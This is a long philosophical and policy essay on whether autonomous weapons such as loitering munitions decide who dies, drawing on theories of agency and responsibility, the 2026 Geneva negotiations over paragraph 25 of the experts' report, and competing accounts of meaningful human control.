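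Misselhorn takes a middle position. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has designed software that would check a planned attack against the laws of war before a weapon fires. Misselhorn would call a weapon with such software a moral agent in a functional sense if it could process the morally relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately. She compares it with Kant's example of a shopkeeper who is honest only because honesty is good for business. Unlike the shopkeeper, whose behaviour only happens to match what morality requires, the machine would apply the moral rule itself, but without the will or understanding of a person who acts from duty.

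Misselhorn denies that this makes the machine responsible. It lacks consciousness, free will and intentionality, and its status as a moral agent depends on people interpreting its outputs. She imagines a chatbot, built to help people in a mental crisis, that keeps running after humanity has died out. The last surviving human would still be a moral agent, but the chatbot would no longer be one, because nobody would be left to read what it wrote.

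List is more willing to let machines bear responsibility. He tentatively holds that artificial systems, like corporations, could qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have engineered them to be moral agents or someone has agreed to take on liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, objects that requiring makers to engineer moral agency is too onerous given the technical difficulties.

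### Robillard's dilemma

Michael Robillard thinks that people who worry about killer robots want to have it both ways. They describe a weapon that makes real decisions, so that its users are not responsible for them, and then deny that the weapon is responsible either. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, calls this incoherent. His reply is a dilemma:

1. An autonomous weapon either is a genuine agent or it isn't.
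2. If it isn't, it is a set of human decision procedures in physical form, and the people who made and fielded it are responsible for what they knew or should have known. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident.
3. If it is a genuine agent, it bears responsibility itself, in proportion to its autonomy, and it also has rights or interests.
4. Either way, there is no harm for which responsibility mysteriously disappears.

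In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), Robillard thinks it much more likely that there are "no killer robots, just us" than that a weapon makes decisions of its own. He compares the weapon's software to an office building full of workers. If the workers followed the same procedures by hand, nobody would think the building had killed anyone, and he sees no moral difference when a computer follows them. He allows that he could be wrong and that a learning machine's decisions might be truly its own. If they were, switching it off, reprogramming it or sending it to fight our wars could be a serious wrong.

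Animals and small children are hard cases for this argument because they are agents in one sense but not in another. An attack dog acts on its own perceptions and desires and has interests, but nobody holds it morally responsible for biting a bystander. Robillard can reply that by "genuine agent" he means something that can respond to moral reasons and bear responsibility. The dog is then not a genuine agent, and the second step of the argument applies to it.

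But the second step is wrong about the dog. A dog's bite is not a human decision procedure in physical form, and a stray dog may bite without any human decision. Something that isn't a moral agent need not be an extension of somebody's will, so Robillard's premise about responsibility needs separate support.

Köhler compares unpredictable machines to the attack dogs that police and armies use as instruments. We already have standards for the people who train and handle these dogs. A trainer must train the dog well enough for the job and warn its handler of the risks. The handler must keep it away from bystanders. If they fail and the dog hurts someone, they are responsible even though the dog acted on its own. Köhler sees no moral difference between using a dog and using an unpredictable machine if each has a five per cent chance of harming a bystander. He would hold the makers and users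 of AI to stricter standards than dog handlers because they have more control.

So even if the munition is a minimal agent, that alone doesn't free its crew of responsibility. This conclusion is much the same as Robillard's, but it leaves room for the intermediate kind of agent that he calls a "weird moral chimera". Such agents are not very weird, since dogs are a common example.

Rights and responsibility are also easier to separate than Robillard's third step suggests. The dog has interests without responsibility, and corporations may have responsibility without interests. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups are moral agents and bear responsibility over and above that of their members. If List is right, an institution can itself be a responsible agent. Robillard's comparison with an office building would then not rule out a responsible weapon, since the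 weapon could be both a human institution in physical form and a responsible agent.

### Learned behaviour and the designer's decision

Learning makes it harder to trace a weapon's behaviour to anyone's decision. A reader who commented on Robillard's article pointed out that the makers of a learning weapon are two steps removed from its strikes, because they program it to learn and to fire according to what it has learned. Many people contribute to the result, and perhaps none of them foresaw it.

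Suppose the loitering munition learned to recognise armed pick-ups from photographs and came to treat any long metal tube on a vehicle as a gun. It then dives on a plumber's van with pipes on the roof. Nobody decided that plumbers' vans were targets, or that pipes counted as guns, so this strike doesn't express a designer's decision in any ordinary sense.

Surprise alone would not make the van strike the munition's own act, though some people would see it that way. In an article for *The Conversation* that draws on medieval theology, David Danks and a co-author say that when a self-driving taxi chooses an option its developer didn't have in mind, the choice is mainly due to the taxi's "will" and the taxi is responsible. But whether an option is unexpected depends on what the developer knew. A taxi can surprise its developer without having a will, just as a rifle with a bent barrel can surprise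 its owner.

Johnson gives a similar example of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them, learning better techniques as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does. She says this doesn't change who acted, because the program learns the way someone programmed it to. *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats* goes further and credits people with "full authorship" over robots' capacities, including their goals. That is true of the decision to build a learning system and the goal people set for it, but it is an exaggeration if it also means they wrote the rule about pipes.

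The people involved did decide to train the munition on those photographs, to accept some rate of error, and to launch it over a town where civilians drive. Under Davidson's test, the crew are the agents of the plumber's death because they launched the munition, even though nobody decided on that strike. The test doesn't settle whom to blame.

Köhler argues that blame depends on how a machine is unpredictable. If nobody can predict whether or how an armed robot will do its job, using it is reckless, and the people who use it are responsible for the result. If the robot is reliable but might still go wrong, their responsibility depends on the size of the risk, the harm that might follow and the care they took. When the risk was low enough and everyone was careful enough, Köhler treats the harm as an accident. People who believe in responsibility gaps, wrongful harms for which nobody can fairly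 be held responsible, think this counts too many harms as accidents.

Bellaby's *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021) reaches a dilemma close to Robillard's by distinguishing machines that act autonomously from machines that possess autonomy. A machine that acts autonomously may have learned its behaviour through many layers, but its programming still limits what it can do, and people remain responsible. A machine that possessed autonomy could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them, which Bellaby thinks would make it too unpredictable to be useful as a weapon. But human soldiers can also refuse orders, and armies still find them useful.

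### Which claims hold for present weapons

A loitering munition behaves in a goal-directed way, at least in the sense that a thermostat does when it heats a room to reach 20 degrees. It searches, and changes course when it detects something, in order to hit a certain kind of target. This description doesn't require a theory of consciousness or free will. A mine is a doubtful case because it reacts to a footstep but doesn't adjust its behaviour to cause one.

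The claim that the munition intended to hit the truck is defensible if functionalism or Dennett's theory is right, and false if intentions require consciousness or Johnson's kind of freedom. The claim that it intended to kill the driver is much weaker, even if one of the first two theories is right. The target profile describes an armed pick-up, and nothing in the munition represents a driver or his death. A weapon whose profile describes people would represent a human shape or a source of body heat, but this falls far short of representing someone's death. It would be harder to deny that a more capable system intended to kill if it had a model of people and of what explosives do to them, particularly if it used that model to choose its attacks.

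There is no good case for calling present weapons morally responsible killers. Johnson, Köhler and Misselhorn all deny that current systems are full moral agents. Floridi and Sanders would call some machines moral agents, but they define the term so that it does not require responsibility. Dennett and List think a future machine could be responsible, Misselhorn doubts it, and Johnson says it could not. If a machine ever were responsible, knew about the driver and freely chose to strike, Hart and Honoré's rule would apply to it as it does to a person. The crew would then be like a commander who sends out a soldier, and the machine, like the soldier, would be the one who killed the driver.

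## Who decides that a particular person dies

On the accounts of Davidson, Bennett, and Hart and Honoré, the crew of the loitering munition killed the driver. It doesn't follow that they decided he would die. A motorist who skids on ice and kills a cyclist hasn't decided that anyone would die. The crew chose to launch the munition, but their decision was about armed pick-ups in general, and people disagree about whether it was also a decision about him.

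### Choosing a class and choosing an individual

The order "attack any armed pick-up in this area" gives a description and leaves open which trucks fit it, or whether any do. "Attack that pick-up" refers to one particular truck, even if what looked like a gun on the back turns out to be a drainpipe.

Philosophers make the same distinction between general thoughts, which are about whatever fits a description, and singular thoughts, which are about a particular individual. W. V. Quine pointed out in 1956 that "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" has two meanings. Ralph may believe that there are spies, as most people do, or he may believe of a certain person that he is a spy. Ralph has somebody to report to the police only in the second case. Philosophers disagree about how a thinker must be connected to a person to have a singular thought about them. Seeing the person is the standard example,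 and many would also accept knowing of them by name from other people's reports.

The rifleman's decision was singular because he was looking at the man he shot. The officer's decision to approve the strike was also singular if he registered the name on the proposal. The munition's crew and the engineer who laid the mine made general decisions. A thought can include a description that fits exactly one person and still not be singular. The engineer might have thought "whoever treads on this first will die", which was true of only one person, but he did not know who that was.

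A decision can also name particular people and still be general. Suppose the software gives the officer a list of 50 names and he approves it without reading it. He has decided that whoever is on the list will be attacked, without having any particular person in mind.

### The argument that the machine decides

In a statement that AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes, the ICRC urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". Yet the ICRC also maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon. Anyone who thinks that the machine nevertheless decides who dies needs an argument for it. The one below is a reconstruction of reasoning that people usually leave unstated:

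1. To decide that a particular person dies is to have that person in mind.
2. No human had the driver in mind.
3. Something must have decided that the driver would die.
4. So the munition decided it.

Premise 2 is true in the invented case, but ordinary artillery casts doubt on premise 1. Suppose a battery commander hears that enemy soldiers are holding a trench behind a ridge. He can't see the trench and doesn't know how many people are in it. He orders his guns to fire, and three soldiers die. He had none of the three in mind, but he meant to kill whoever was in the trench, and it would be strange for him to say afterwards that he had never decided on their deaths. If his general decision was enough, premise 1 is false, and the crew may have decided on the driver's death in the same way.

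In a narrow sense of "decided," the commander decided only to shell the trench, and nobody decided that those three soldiers in particular would die. But using the word that way means rejecting premise 3, because nobody thinks the shells decided it.

The trench differs from the pick-up in an important way, because the commander fixed the place and time of the attack, so his order covered whoever was there at that moment. The crew left both open, within limits. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) is concerned with attacks whose planners "do not stipulate specific times and places" for the use of force and rely on sensors and target profiles to carry out their decision. A weaker version of premise 1 might therefore survive, in which deciding that someone dies requires either having them in mind or fixing where and when the force will fall. The crew fail that test, and the engineer half passes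 it, since he knew the exact spot but not the day.

The mine is a problem for premise 3. Nobody had the victim in mind, and hardly anyone thinks that a pressure plate makes decisions. The engineer's general decision and the victim's walk along the path together determined who died. A lottery works in much the same way. The organisers decide that whoever holds the winning ticket gets the prize, and a drum produces the number. Somebody wins, although neither the organisers nor the drum decided that she would.

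A defender of premise 3 can reply that the munition, unlike a lottery drum, has to determine whether the object below it is an armed pick-up, and can get this wrong. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), calls the last part of this task "individuation", which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one somebody has classified as a target. Someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

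Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. Before launch, people decide that active hostile radars are targets, compile a library of their signals and set the confidence required for a match. The Harpy then circles over an area, compares the emissions it detects with the library and dives at the source if they match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Because people choose the type of target and the weapon selects the particular radar, Sari objects to treating selection as a single act by either a human or a machine. NATO's targeting procedure divides selection into stages, from political guidance on which kinds of target to consider through to a final check just before the strike.

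So the defender of premise 3 is right that something remains to be settled after launch and that no human settles it. But the munition settles only whether an object fits a description. Premise 1 counts against the further claim that the munition decided that the driver would die. If deciding on a death requires having the victim in mind, the munition could have decided on this one only if it had the driver in mind, and its target profile represented only a truck. The munition was tracking this particular truck, which the crew never did, but neither was tracking the driver.

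The argument therefore doesn't show that the machine decided. Someone troubled by the driver's death could keep the first two premises and drop the third. They would then object that nobody decided this man should die, which is about as troubling as a machine deciding it.

### Software as a human decision made earlier

A 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog has a section headed "Autonomous control is human control". Posts there do not represent the organisation's position unless they say so, and this one is a good deal more relaxed about autonomous weapons than the ICRC is. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

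1. The software in an autonomous weapon consists of instructions that people wrote.
2. Those instructions define when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. Even if the weapon learns, people specified the process by which it learns.
3. So, malfunctions aside, whatever the weapon does is the execution of a process that people defined.
4. Using the weapon is therefore a way of exercising human control, whether or not anyone can intervene while it operates.

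On this view, an army that chooses between a rifle and a loitering munition is choosing between a decision that a person makes "live" and a procedure that people specified earlier, not between a human decision and a machine's. The post accepts that such a weapon "selects" targets in a technical sense, but finds the word misleading. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, makes a similar point about responsibility. It says machines are "not intervening moral agents" and warns that describing them in human terms could wrongly suggest that people are less responsible.

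This is a good answer to anyone who imagines that the munition takes the decision away from its crew, but it is weaker support for the claim that a human decided on the driver's death. The programmers defined a procedure, perhaps years earlier, and the crew started it. Neither had him in mind, and combining their decisions doesn't produce a thought about him. The post comes close to conceding this when it says that the kind of decision humans make may change. Operators may still pick individual targets, or they may make "broader, more policy-like decisions", which are general, and rely on software to apply them.

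One reader commenting on the post asked whether a programmer's choice of software architecture amounts to an assessment that a particular object is a military target. Another doubted that programmers remain in control once a weapon has learned something they couldn't anticipate. The reply was that developers would have to limit what the weapon could learn and check that the results stayed within those limits. It left open whether they must foresee every change in behaviour or only keep the behaviour within acceptable bounds. Such limits could stop a munition from learning to attack ambulances, but they would not lead anyone to consider a particular truck.

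Another 2018 post on the same blog, written from the ICRC's perspective, answers the claim that autonomous control is human control. It accepts that people develop, deploy and activate these weapons, but argues that there must also be "a sufficiently close connection" between the intent of the person who activates the weapon and the consequences of the specific attack that results.

This demand moves the question from who wrote the procedure to how well the result matches what the user meant. Suppose the crew wanted to stop fighters from reaching a front line, and the munition hits a pick-up full of fighters on the road there. The crew had no particular truck in mind, but they intended this kind of strike. Now suppose the truck is parked outside a wedding, and its owner has just sold it to a farmer who hasn't yet removed the gun. The truck fits the target profile and the munition has followed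 its human-written instructions perfectly, but the crew meant to attack fighters and would have called off the strike if they had known. The first post could treat this as a failure too, since it defines meaningful control partly by whether an operation fulfils the commander's intent, but knowing only that people wrote the software would not reveal the failure.

The ICRC post accepts some autonomy, subject to limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the surroundings. It doesn't claim that the machine decides, or require the user to have each victim in mind. The limits make the user's decision more specific. "Any armed pick-up on this stretch of desert road in the next ten minutes" leaves much less to the munition than "any armed pick-up in the province this month". The post finds the loss of human intent most serious when the weapon targets people directly, and suggests that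 this might rule out such weapons. But "sufficiently close" is not a measurement, so two people could accept the demand and still disagree about whether the crew's launch met it.

### Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report

Governments have had to put the difference between a class and an individual into words. Paragraph 25 of the experts' report of September 2026 characterises lethal autonomous weapons for the purposes of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks are held. It identifies the weapons that the rest of the report covers and that any later treaty might cover, but it doesn't prohibit or permit anything.

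The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person had set the target's parameters. The loitering munition plainly qualified. By June 2026 the draft also had an exclusion. In the version delegates discussed on 31 August, a weapon did not count if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". American policy already made a similar distinction by placing semi-autonomous weapons in a separate category. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these weapons engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected.

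The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had added the second "specific" to make clear that it applied to groups as well as to single targets. Several delegations wanted him to move it, so that the text would read "group of specific targets". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate in a transcript that speech-recognition software produced and that the UN does not treat as an official record. The transcript could have the word order wrong in places, but so many speakers contrasted the two phrases that there is little doubt what they were.

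"Specific group of targets" means that the group has to be specific, while "group of specific targets" means that each target does. The ICRC feared that someone could read the first phrase as covering a whole category, such as tanks in general. Under that reading, a person would choose the category and the weapon would choose the individual tank, but the weapon would not count as autonomous. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period.

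Pakistan argued that the exclusion could cancel the sentence before it, which said that a weapon still counts if a human determines only "a set of potential targets" or their characteristics. Its reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. Under the first sentence, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have determined only the characteristics of its potential targets.
2. Under the second, it does not count if people have determined a specific group of targets.
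3. In practice, armed forces determine groups of targets by their characteristics.
4. If such a group is "specific", the second sentence excludes the very weapons that the first was meant to keep in.

Pakistan preferred an earlier wording that mentioned only "the specific target or targets". Failing that, it asked the meeting to record that a group picked out solely by its characteristics is not a specific group.

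Bangladesh went further. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, it wanted the phrase "group of specific targets" because a human would then have determined the individual targets within the group. It said human control should not end with defining a category of targets. This comes close to demanding a separate decision about every object the weapon attacks.

The chair had already explained, when he introduced the paragraph that morning, that he chose the word order deliberately. If every member of the group had to be a specific target, he said, mentioning the group would be superfluous. That is a fair point about the drafting, although Bangladesh and the ICRC wanted the change so that every member would have to be a specific target. Russia accepted "specific group of targets" but refused the alternative. Its explanation is hard to follow, at least in the English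 transcript, and Brazil still listed Russia among the delegations that wanted to move the word. South Korea was willing to keep the chair's text if everyone agreed on what it meant.

Others objected to the first sentence. China wanted to delete it because it might cover ordinary missiles. Israel thought that determining "a set of potential targets" sounded too much like determining a specific group, and proposed "a set of characteristics of potential targets" instead. Israel's wording is arguably the clearest statement of the contrast between people choosing a description and people choosing targets.

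### The chair's recorded understanding

Paragraph 25 remained open almost to the end. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a further set of suggestions from the chair, dated 31 August, that dealt only with this paragraph. On 3 September he asked delegates to leave it alone because it "might also still change", according to the United Nations transcript.

On the evening of 4 September, hours before the report was adopted, the second sentence still contained the phrase "specific group of targets". The chair then read out the understanding on which he said the group had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, the phrase refers to a grouping that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A category within which the weapon itself determines what to attack is not a specific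 group, so a weapon used in that way still counts as autonomous. Nobody disputed this when he invited comments.

The chair thus kept his word order and gave Pakistan most of what it had asked for. States adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The report isn't legally binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes, and the chair's explanation of the paragraph isn't part of its text. A government that later wants to read "specific group" more loosely would have to explain little more than why it stayed silent.

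The understanding makes the loitering munition in the original case an autonomous weapon, because the crew chose only a category, armed pick-ups within 20 square kilometres, and the munition found the truck. If instead a scout sees a convoy of six armed pick-ups at 09:50 and the crew send the munition after it, they have a singular thought about the convoy, but not about any one truck in it. On the chair's reading they have determined a specific group, so the exclusion applies even though the munition picks which of the six trucks to hit. If the wording were "group of specific targets", the exclusion would apply only if the crew had determined each of the six trucks. That wording would also make it easier to say what happens if a seventh truck joins at 10:15, which nobody has determined but which now belongs to a convoy that the crew identified.

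The convoy raises a further difficulty. The chair also said that the characterisation depends on what a weapon "is capable of" doing, not on what it was designed to do. The munition can find its own pick-ups whether or not a scout has seen a convoy, so its capability places it inside the characterisation on every mission, including this one, where the exclusion would take it out. The chair asked delegates to read the two sentences "together and consistently", but that doesn't settle which should prevail. Norway had already remarked on 31 August that the relation between them was not entirely clear, and was content to call this constructive ambiguity and deal with it later.

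Brazil pointed out that even a munition sent after one specific target might search for it for hours or days, while the circumstances that justified the attack changed. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only when people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland, Panama and Ireland supported the addition, and Ireland observed that the operator's assessment of the target gets worse the longer the weapon operates. The understanding that the chair recorded covers who must determine the target group, but not how long before the strike they may do so. If the crew send the munition after a pick-up that the scout saw at 09:50 and it hits that truck two days later, someone else may be driving.

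## How near a person is to a killing, and when nearness amounts to control

A person can be close to a killing physically, in time, in what they know, or in several other ways, and someone who is close in one way is often remote in another. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, says that autonomous weapons put distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. The study uses distance in space to mean uncertainty about where within an area the weapon will strike, and treats the user's physical remoteness, an old complaint about drones and long-range missiles, as a separate matter.

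Six measures cover most of what people mean by nearness:

- distance in space between the person and the victim
- time between the last human act and the death
- knowledge of the target
- specificity of intention, or how narrowly the decision picks out who or what to hit
- power to stop the strike after that last act
- the number of other people who contributed

Knowledge and intention are easy to confuse. An officer may know very little about the man he intends to kill and a great deal about the man's neighbour.

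We need a few more details to compare the four test cases. Suppose the rifleman is 200 metres from his victim, the munition's crew are 15 kilometres from the truck, and the officer is 1,000 kilometres from the named man. The crew have no video link and can't call the munition back. The named man dies an hour after the officer approves the strike, and the officer can cancel it until shortly before impact.

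| Measure | Rifle shot | Mine | Loitering munition | Approved strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at the last human act | 200 m | Standing on the spot | 15 km | 1,000 km |
| Time until the death | Under a second | A year | 40 minutes | An hour |
| Knowledge of the target | Sees the man, doesn't know his name | Knows the spot, nothing about the victim | Knows the type of vehicle | Knows the name and what the proposal reports |
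| Intention | This man | Whoever treads here | Any armed pick-up in 20 sq km | This named man |
| Power to stop it afterwards | None | Could dig it up for a year | None | Could cancel for most of an hour |
| Other contributors | Very few | Few | Designers, whoever wrote the target profile | Developers, analysts, informants, whoever carries out the strike |

One person is clearly nearer than another only if they are at least as near on every measure. Only one of the six pairs among the four cases passes this test. The rifleman is at least as near as the munition's crew on every measure. He is nearer than the officer in space and time, but the officer could still have stopped the strike. The engineer who laid the mine stood where the victim would die and had a year to dig it up, but he knew nothing about her. If the crew had an abort button, the rifleman would no longer be clearly nearer than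 them.

The same five pairs still conflict if we delete the row for distance, which many people would say doesn't matter in itself. We could give each measure a weight and add up the scores, but we would first have to know what we wanted nearness for. Someone trying to prevent mistakes would give a lot of weight to the power to stop, while someone who thinks a killer should at least have had the victim in mind would give most of the weight to intention.

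### What the loop labels leave out

The loop labels reflect a person's power to order or stop a strike and nothing else in the table, so the rifleman and the officer have the same label.

A finer scale helps a little. In 2019 the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini adapted one from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, distinguish five levels, from most human control to least:

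1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement after activation.

The rifleman is at level 1 and the officer at level 3, though both are in the loop. The mine and the munition are both at level 5, even though one order was 40 minutes old and the other a year old. Level 3 also covers both an officer who approves a strike in 30 seconds and one who spends a day checking it. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if approval is only a rubber stamp, the weapon may in effect be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

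Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default for all weapons and let states agree on exceptions. They would accept level 4 for purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome. They would accept level 3 for targets that people had already chosen when planning the attack, because the person approving the strike then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. In that case, nearness through a specific intention earlier on makes up for a smaller role at the end. In a longer paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, they add that level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control, which would rule out the crew's munition however short its search.

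### One second, ten minutes, an hour, a week, a year

People most often propose limiting the length of the search, so this example changes only that. An operator might launch a loitering munition with an order to attack any armed pick-up in the area. The munition can land on roofs to save power and wait as long as she likes. It might search for one second before it finds and strikes a truck, or for ten minutes, an hour, a week or a year.

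If it strikes after one second, most people would say that she decided on the attack. If it strikes after a year, when she may have forgotten about it, the case looks much more like the mine. But it is hard to say where the change happens:

1. If the munition strikes one second after launch, the operator decided on the strike.
2. If she decided on a strike that comes some number of seconds after launch, she would also have decided on it if it had come one second later.
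3. So she decided on a strike that comes a year after launch.

This resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough of them does. The usual lesson is that "heap" is vague, and perhaps "decided" is too. Rules can still draw a line where a concept is vague. Governments set speed limits even though there is no precise speed at which driving becomes dangerous. States could likewise limit searches to an hour without claiming that anything changes at exactly that point.

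The other possibility is that time is the wrong thing to measure, because the facts an operator relied on when she launched the munition may change faster in some places than in others. They may not change at all during an hour over an empty desert, but in a market town a wedding may start, children may set off for school, and a different person may be driving the truck within the same hour.

A simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that what the operator believed at launch has a half-life, *h*, which is the time after which there is an even chance that something important in it has stopped being true. If such changes happen at a constant rate, the probability that her picture still holds after a time *t* is

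P(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The half-lives here are invented: ten minutes for the town and 30 days for the desert.

| Length of search | Picture still holds, town | Picture still holds, desert |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Ten minutes | 50% | 99.98% |
| One hour | 1.6% | 99.9% |
| One week | Practically 0 | 85% |
| One year | Practically 0 | 0.02% |

On these figures, an hour over the desert degrades her picture about as much as one second over the town. The model also helps explain why the puzzle is tempting. Each extra second over the town lowers the probability by only about 0.1% of its current value, so no single second looks important, although 3,600 of these reductions accumulate in an hour.

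Real changes don't happen at a constant rate. A street may stay empty all night and fill up when people leave a mosque or a factory. Even so, the model supports using time as a proxy for how much the situation is likely to have changed. Boulanin and colleagues similarly say, without calculations, that longer searches generally make the consequences less predictable, to a degree that depends on the weapon and the surroundings. Time also matters less for a warship, which will still be a warship tomorrow, than for a house, which stops being a military target when the soldiers leave it.

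Nobody can say exactly how likely the picture must be to stay accurate before a launch is acceptable, so the threshold is still vague. But it is now a probability that bears on the decision, rather than a number of minutes. A time limit may still be the best rule in practice, because checking a clock is much easier than estimating how fast a town is changing.

The length of the search doesn't determine whether the operator decided that this particular truck should be hit. If she had never seen the truck, her decision was general, even if the munition struck after one second. Her decision was about that truck if she had picked it out herself, even if the munition then followed it for a week. In either case she finished deciding at launch, and as the search goes on, what the munition does matches her decision less closely.

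An operator might also keep making decisions after the launch. If she watches live video for a week and can recall the munition, she makes a new choice each time she lets it continue. Her last act is therefore always recent, even if she launched the munition days earlier.

### What a person must know and do to have control

Nearness matters to most people in this debate because they want someone to be in control. Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the discussion from 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute the phrase's success partly to its "constructive ambiguity", which allowed governments to accept it without agreeing on what it required.

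Two American scholars of military technology, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, tried to make it more definite in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They proposed three components:

- The people who operate weapons make informed, conscious decisions about using them.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
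- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the operators have trained on it, so that they can control its use effectively.

None of these components requires a person to be near the victim or to see them, so the standard can apply to artillery and other weapons that armies have long used against people they can't see. The rifleman clearly meets the standard if his training was adequate. The munition's crew could meet it too, if they know how the munition behaves and have good reason to think that only fighters drive armed pick-ups in the area. The officer certainly makes a conscious decision, but he may do worse than the crew because 30 seconds may not be enough time to make an informed one.

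Horowitz and Scharre don't list the power to stop a strike as a separate component, but other definitions often do. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, credit the researchers Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund with identifying four elements that existing definitions share: operators with adequate training and information, a way for them to intervene in time, predictable and reliable equipment, and a system of accountability that covers the weapon's whole life. The rifleman lacks the second element once the bullet has left the barrel, but this hardly matters because the bullet arrives before anything can change. The power to intervene becomes important when a weapon keeps searching after its user's information starts to go out of date.

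### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a very different account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). As Liu and Xu explain in *Human-controllable AI* (2025), they based it on the theory of "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for human responsibility. On that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons.

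Guidance control doesn't require the power to do otherwise. In one of Fischer's examples, a learner steers a car to the right. The instructor has a second set of controls and would have forced the car to the right if the learner had tried to go left. The learner couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she still guided it. If this kind of control is enough, a person doesn't need an abort button to have control.

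Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the theory into two conditions for controlling a machine:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** Someone can trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

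Suppose the crew would regard a school bus beside the truck as a reason not to strike. The munition tracks that reason only if the presence of the bus would stop it from striking. To test this, an engineer would have to examine how the munition would behave in other situations, as well as what it did on the day.

A mine does badly on tracking because its pressure plate responds the same way to a soldier and a child. It can do well on tracing, since the engineer who buried it may understand perfectly what it will do. A weapon running on a large learned network might do well on tracking, holding off whenever its users would want it to, but fail on tracing because nobody, including its makers, understood it well enough.

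On this account, a distant designer may have more control over a strike than an operator who is close to it. Five years before a war, a designer might make a munition break off whenever it detects a bus or an ambulance. During the war, a soldier might watch that munition as a dot on a screen, with orders to press an abort button if a light turns red. The soldier is nearer in time and can stop the strike, but he can't see a bus, and if the light fails he has little way of knowing when to press the button. The munition's behaviour reflects the designer's reasons much more than his.

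This result is odd because a weapon that nobody can stop could count as being under full human control. A supporter could reply that people often control events through arrangements they made earlier. Someone who puts a guard on a circular saw controls whether it can cut fingers, even when that person is asleep. But the guard protects against one danger its maker knew about. A weapon's designer, working five years before a war, can't know which reasons will matter in a particular street, and the commander who launches the weapon may have different reasons. Deciding whose reasons are "relevant" under the tracking condition requires some further theory.

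Boulanin and colleagues disagree, holding that human involvement at earlier stages can't substitute for control at the point of use, where people have to judge the specific attack. Some of the disagreement is about machines that don't exist. If a weapon responded to everything its users would care about, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that the designer had done enough. A munition that recognises a pick-up by its shape doesn't respond to the fact that a farmer bought the truck yesterday, so it fails their test too.

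### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its user

Boulanin and colleagues say that people who use an autonomous weapon must be reasonably certain what effects it will have where they use it, and must exercise judgement and intent over the force in each specific attack. They group the ways of meeting these requirements into three kinds of control.

Controls on the weapon limit what it may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and how much damage it can do. They also include fail-safe mechanisms, such as one that destroys a munition if it leaves its area. Controls on the environment keep the wrong people and objects away, for example by closing a stretch of sea to civilian ships. Controls through human-machine interaction let people watch the weapon, step in and switch it off.

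The munition's crew could combine a narrower order, such as ten minutes over one stretch of desert road, with checkpoints that turn civilian traffic away and a video link with an abort button. Each measure affects a different row of the table. The order makes their intention more specific, the checkpoints make their beliefs about the road more likely to stay true, and the button gives them the power to stop the attack.

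The controls can partly make up for one another, but each can fail. If an enemy jams the video link, the crew must rely on limits they set before launch. Armies tried to control the area around mines with fences and warning signs, but these were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians, according to Boulanin and colleagues. A treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Even when a link works, the machine may respond milliseconds to minutes after a person's decision. If the delay is two minutes and the munition dives in 20 seconds, the crew cannot stop the dive once it has begun.

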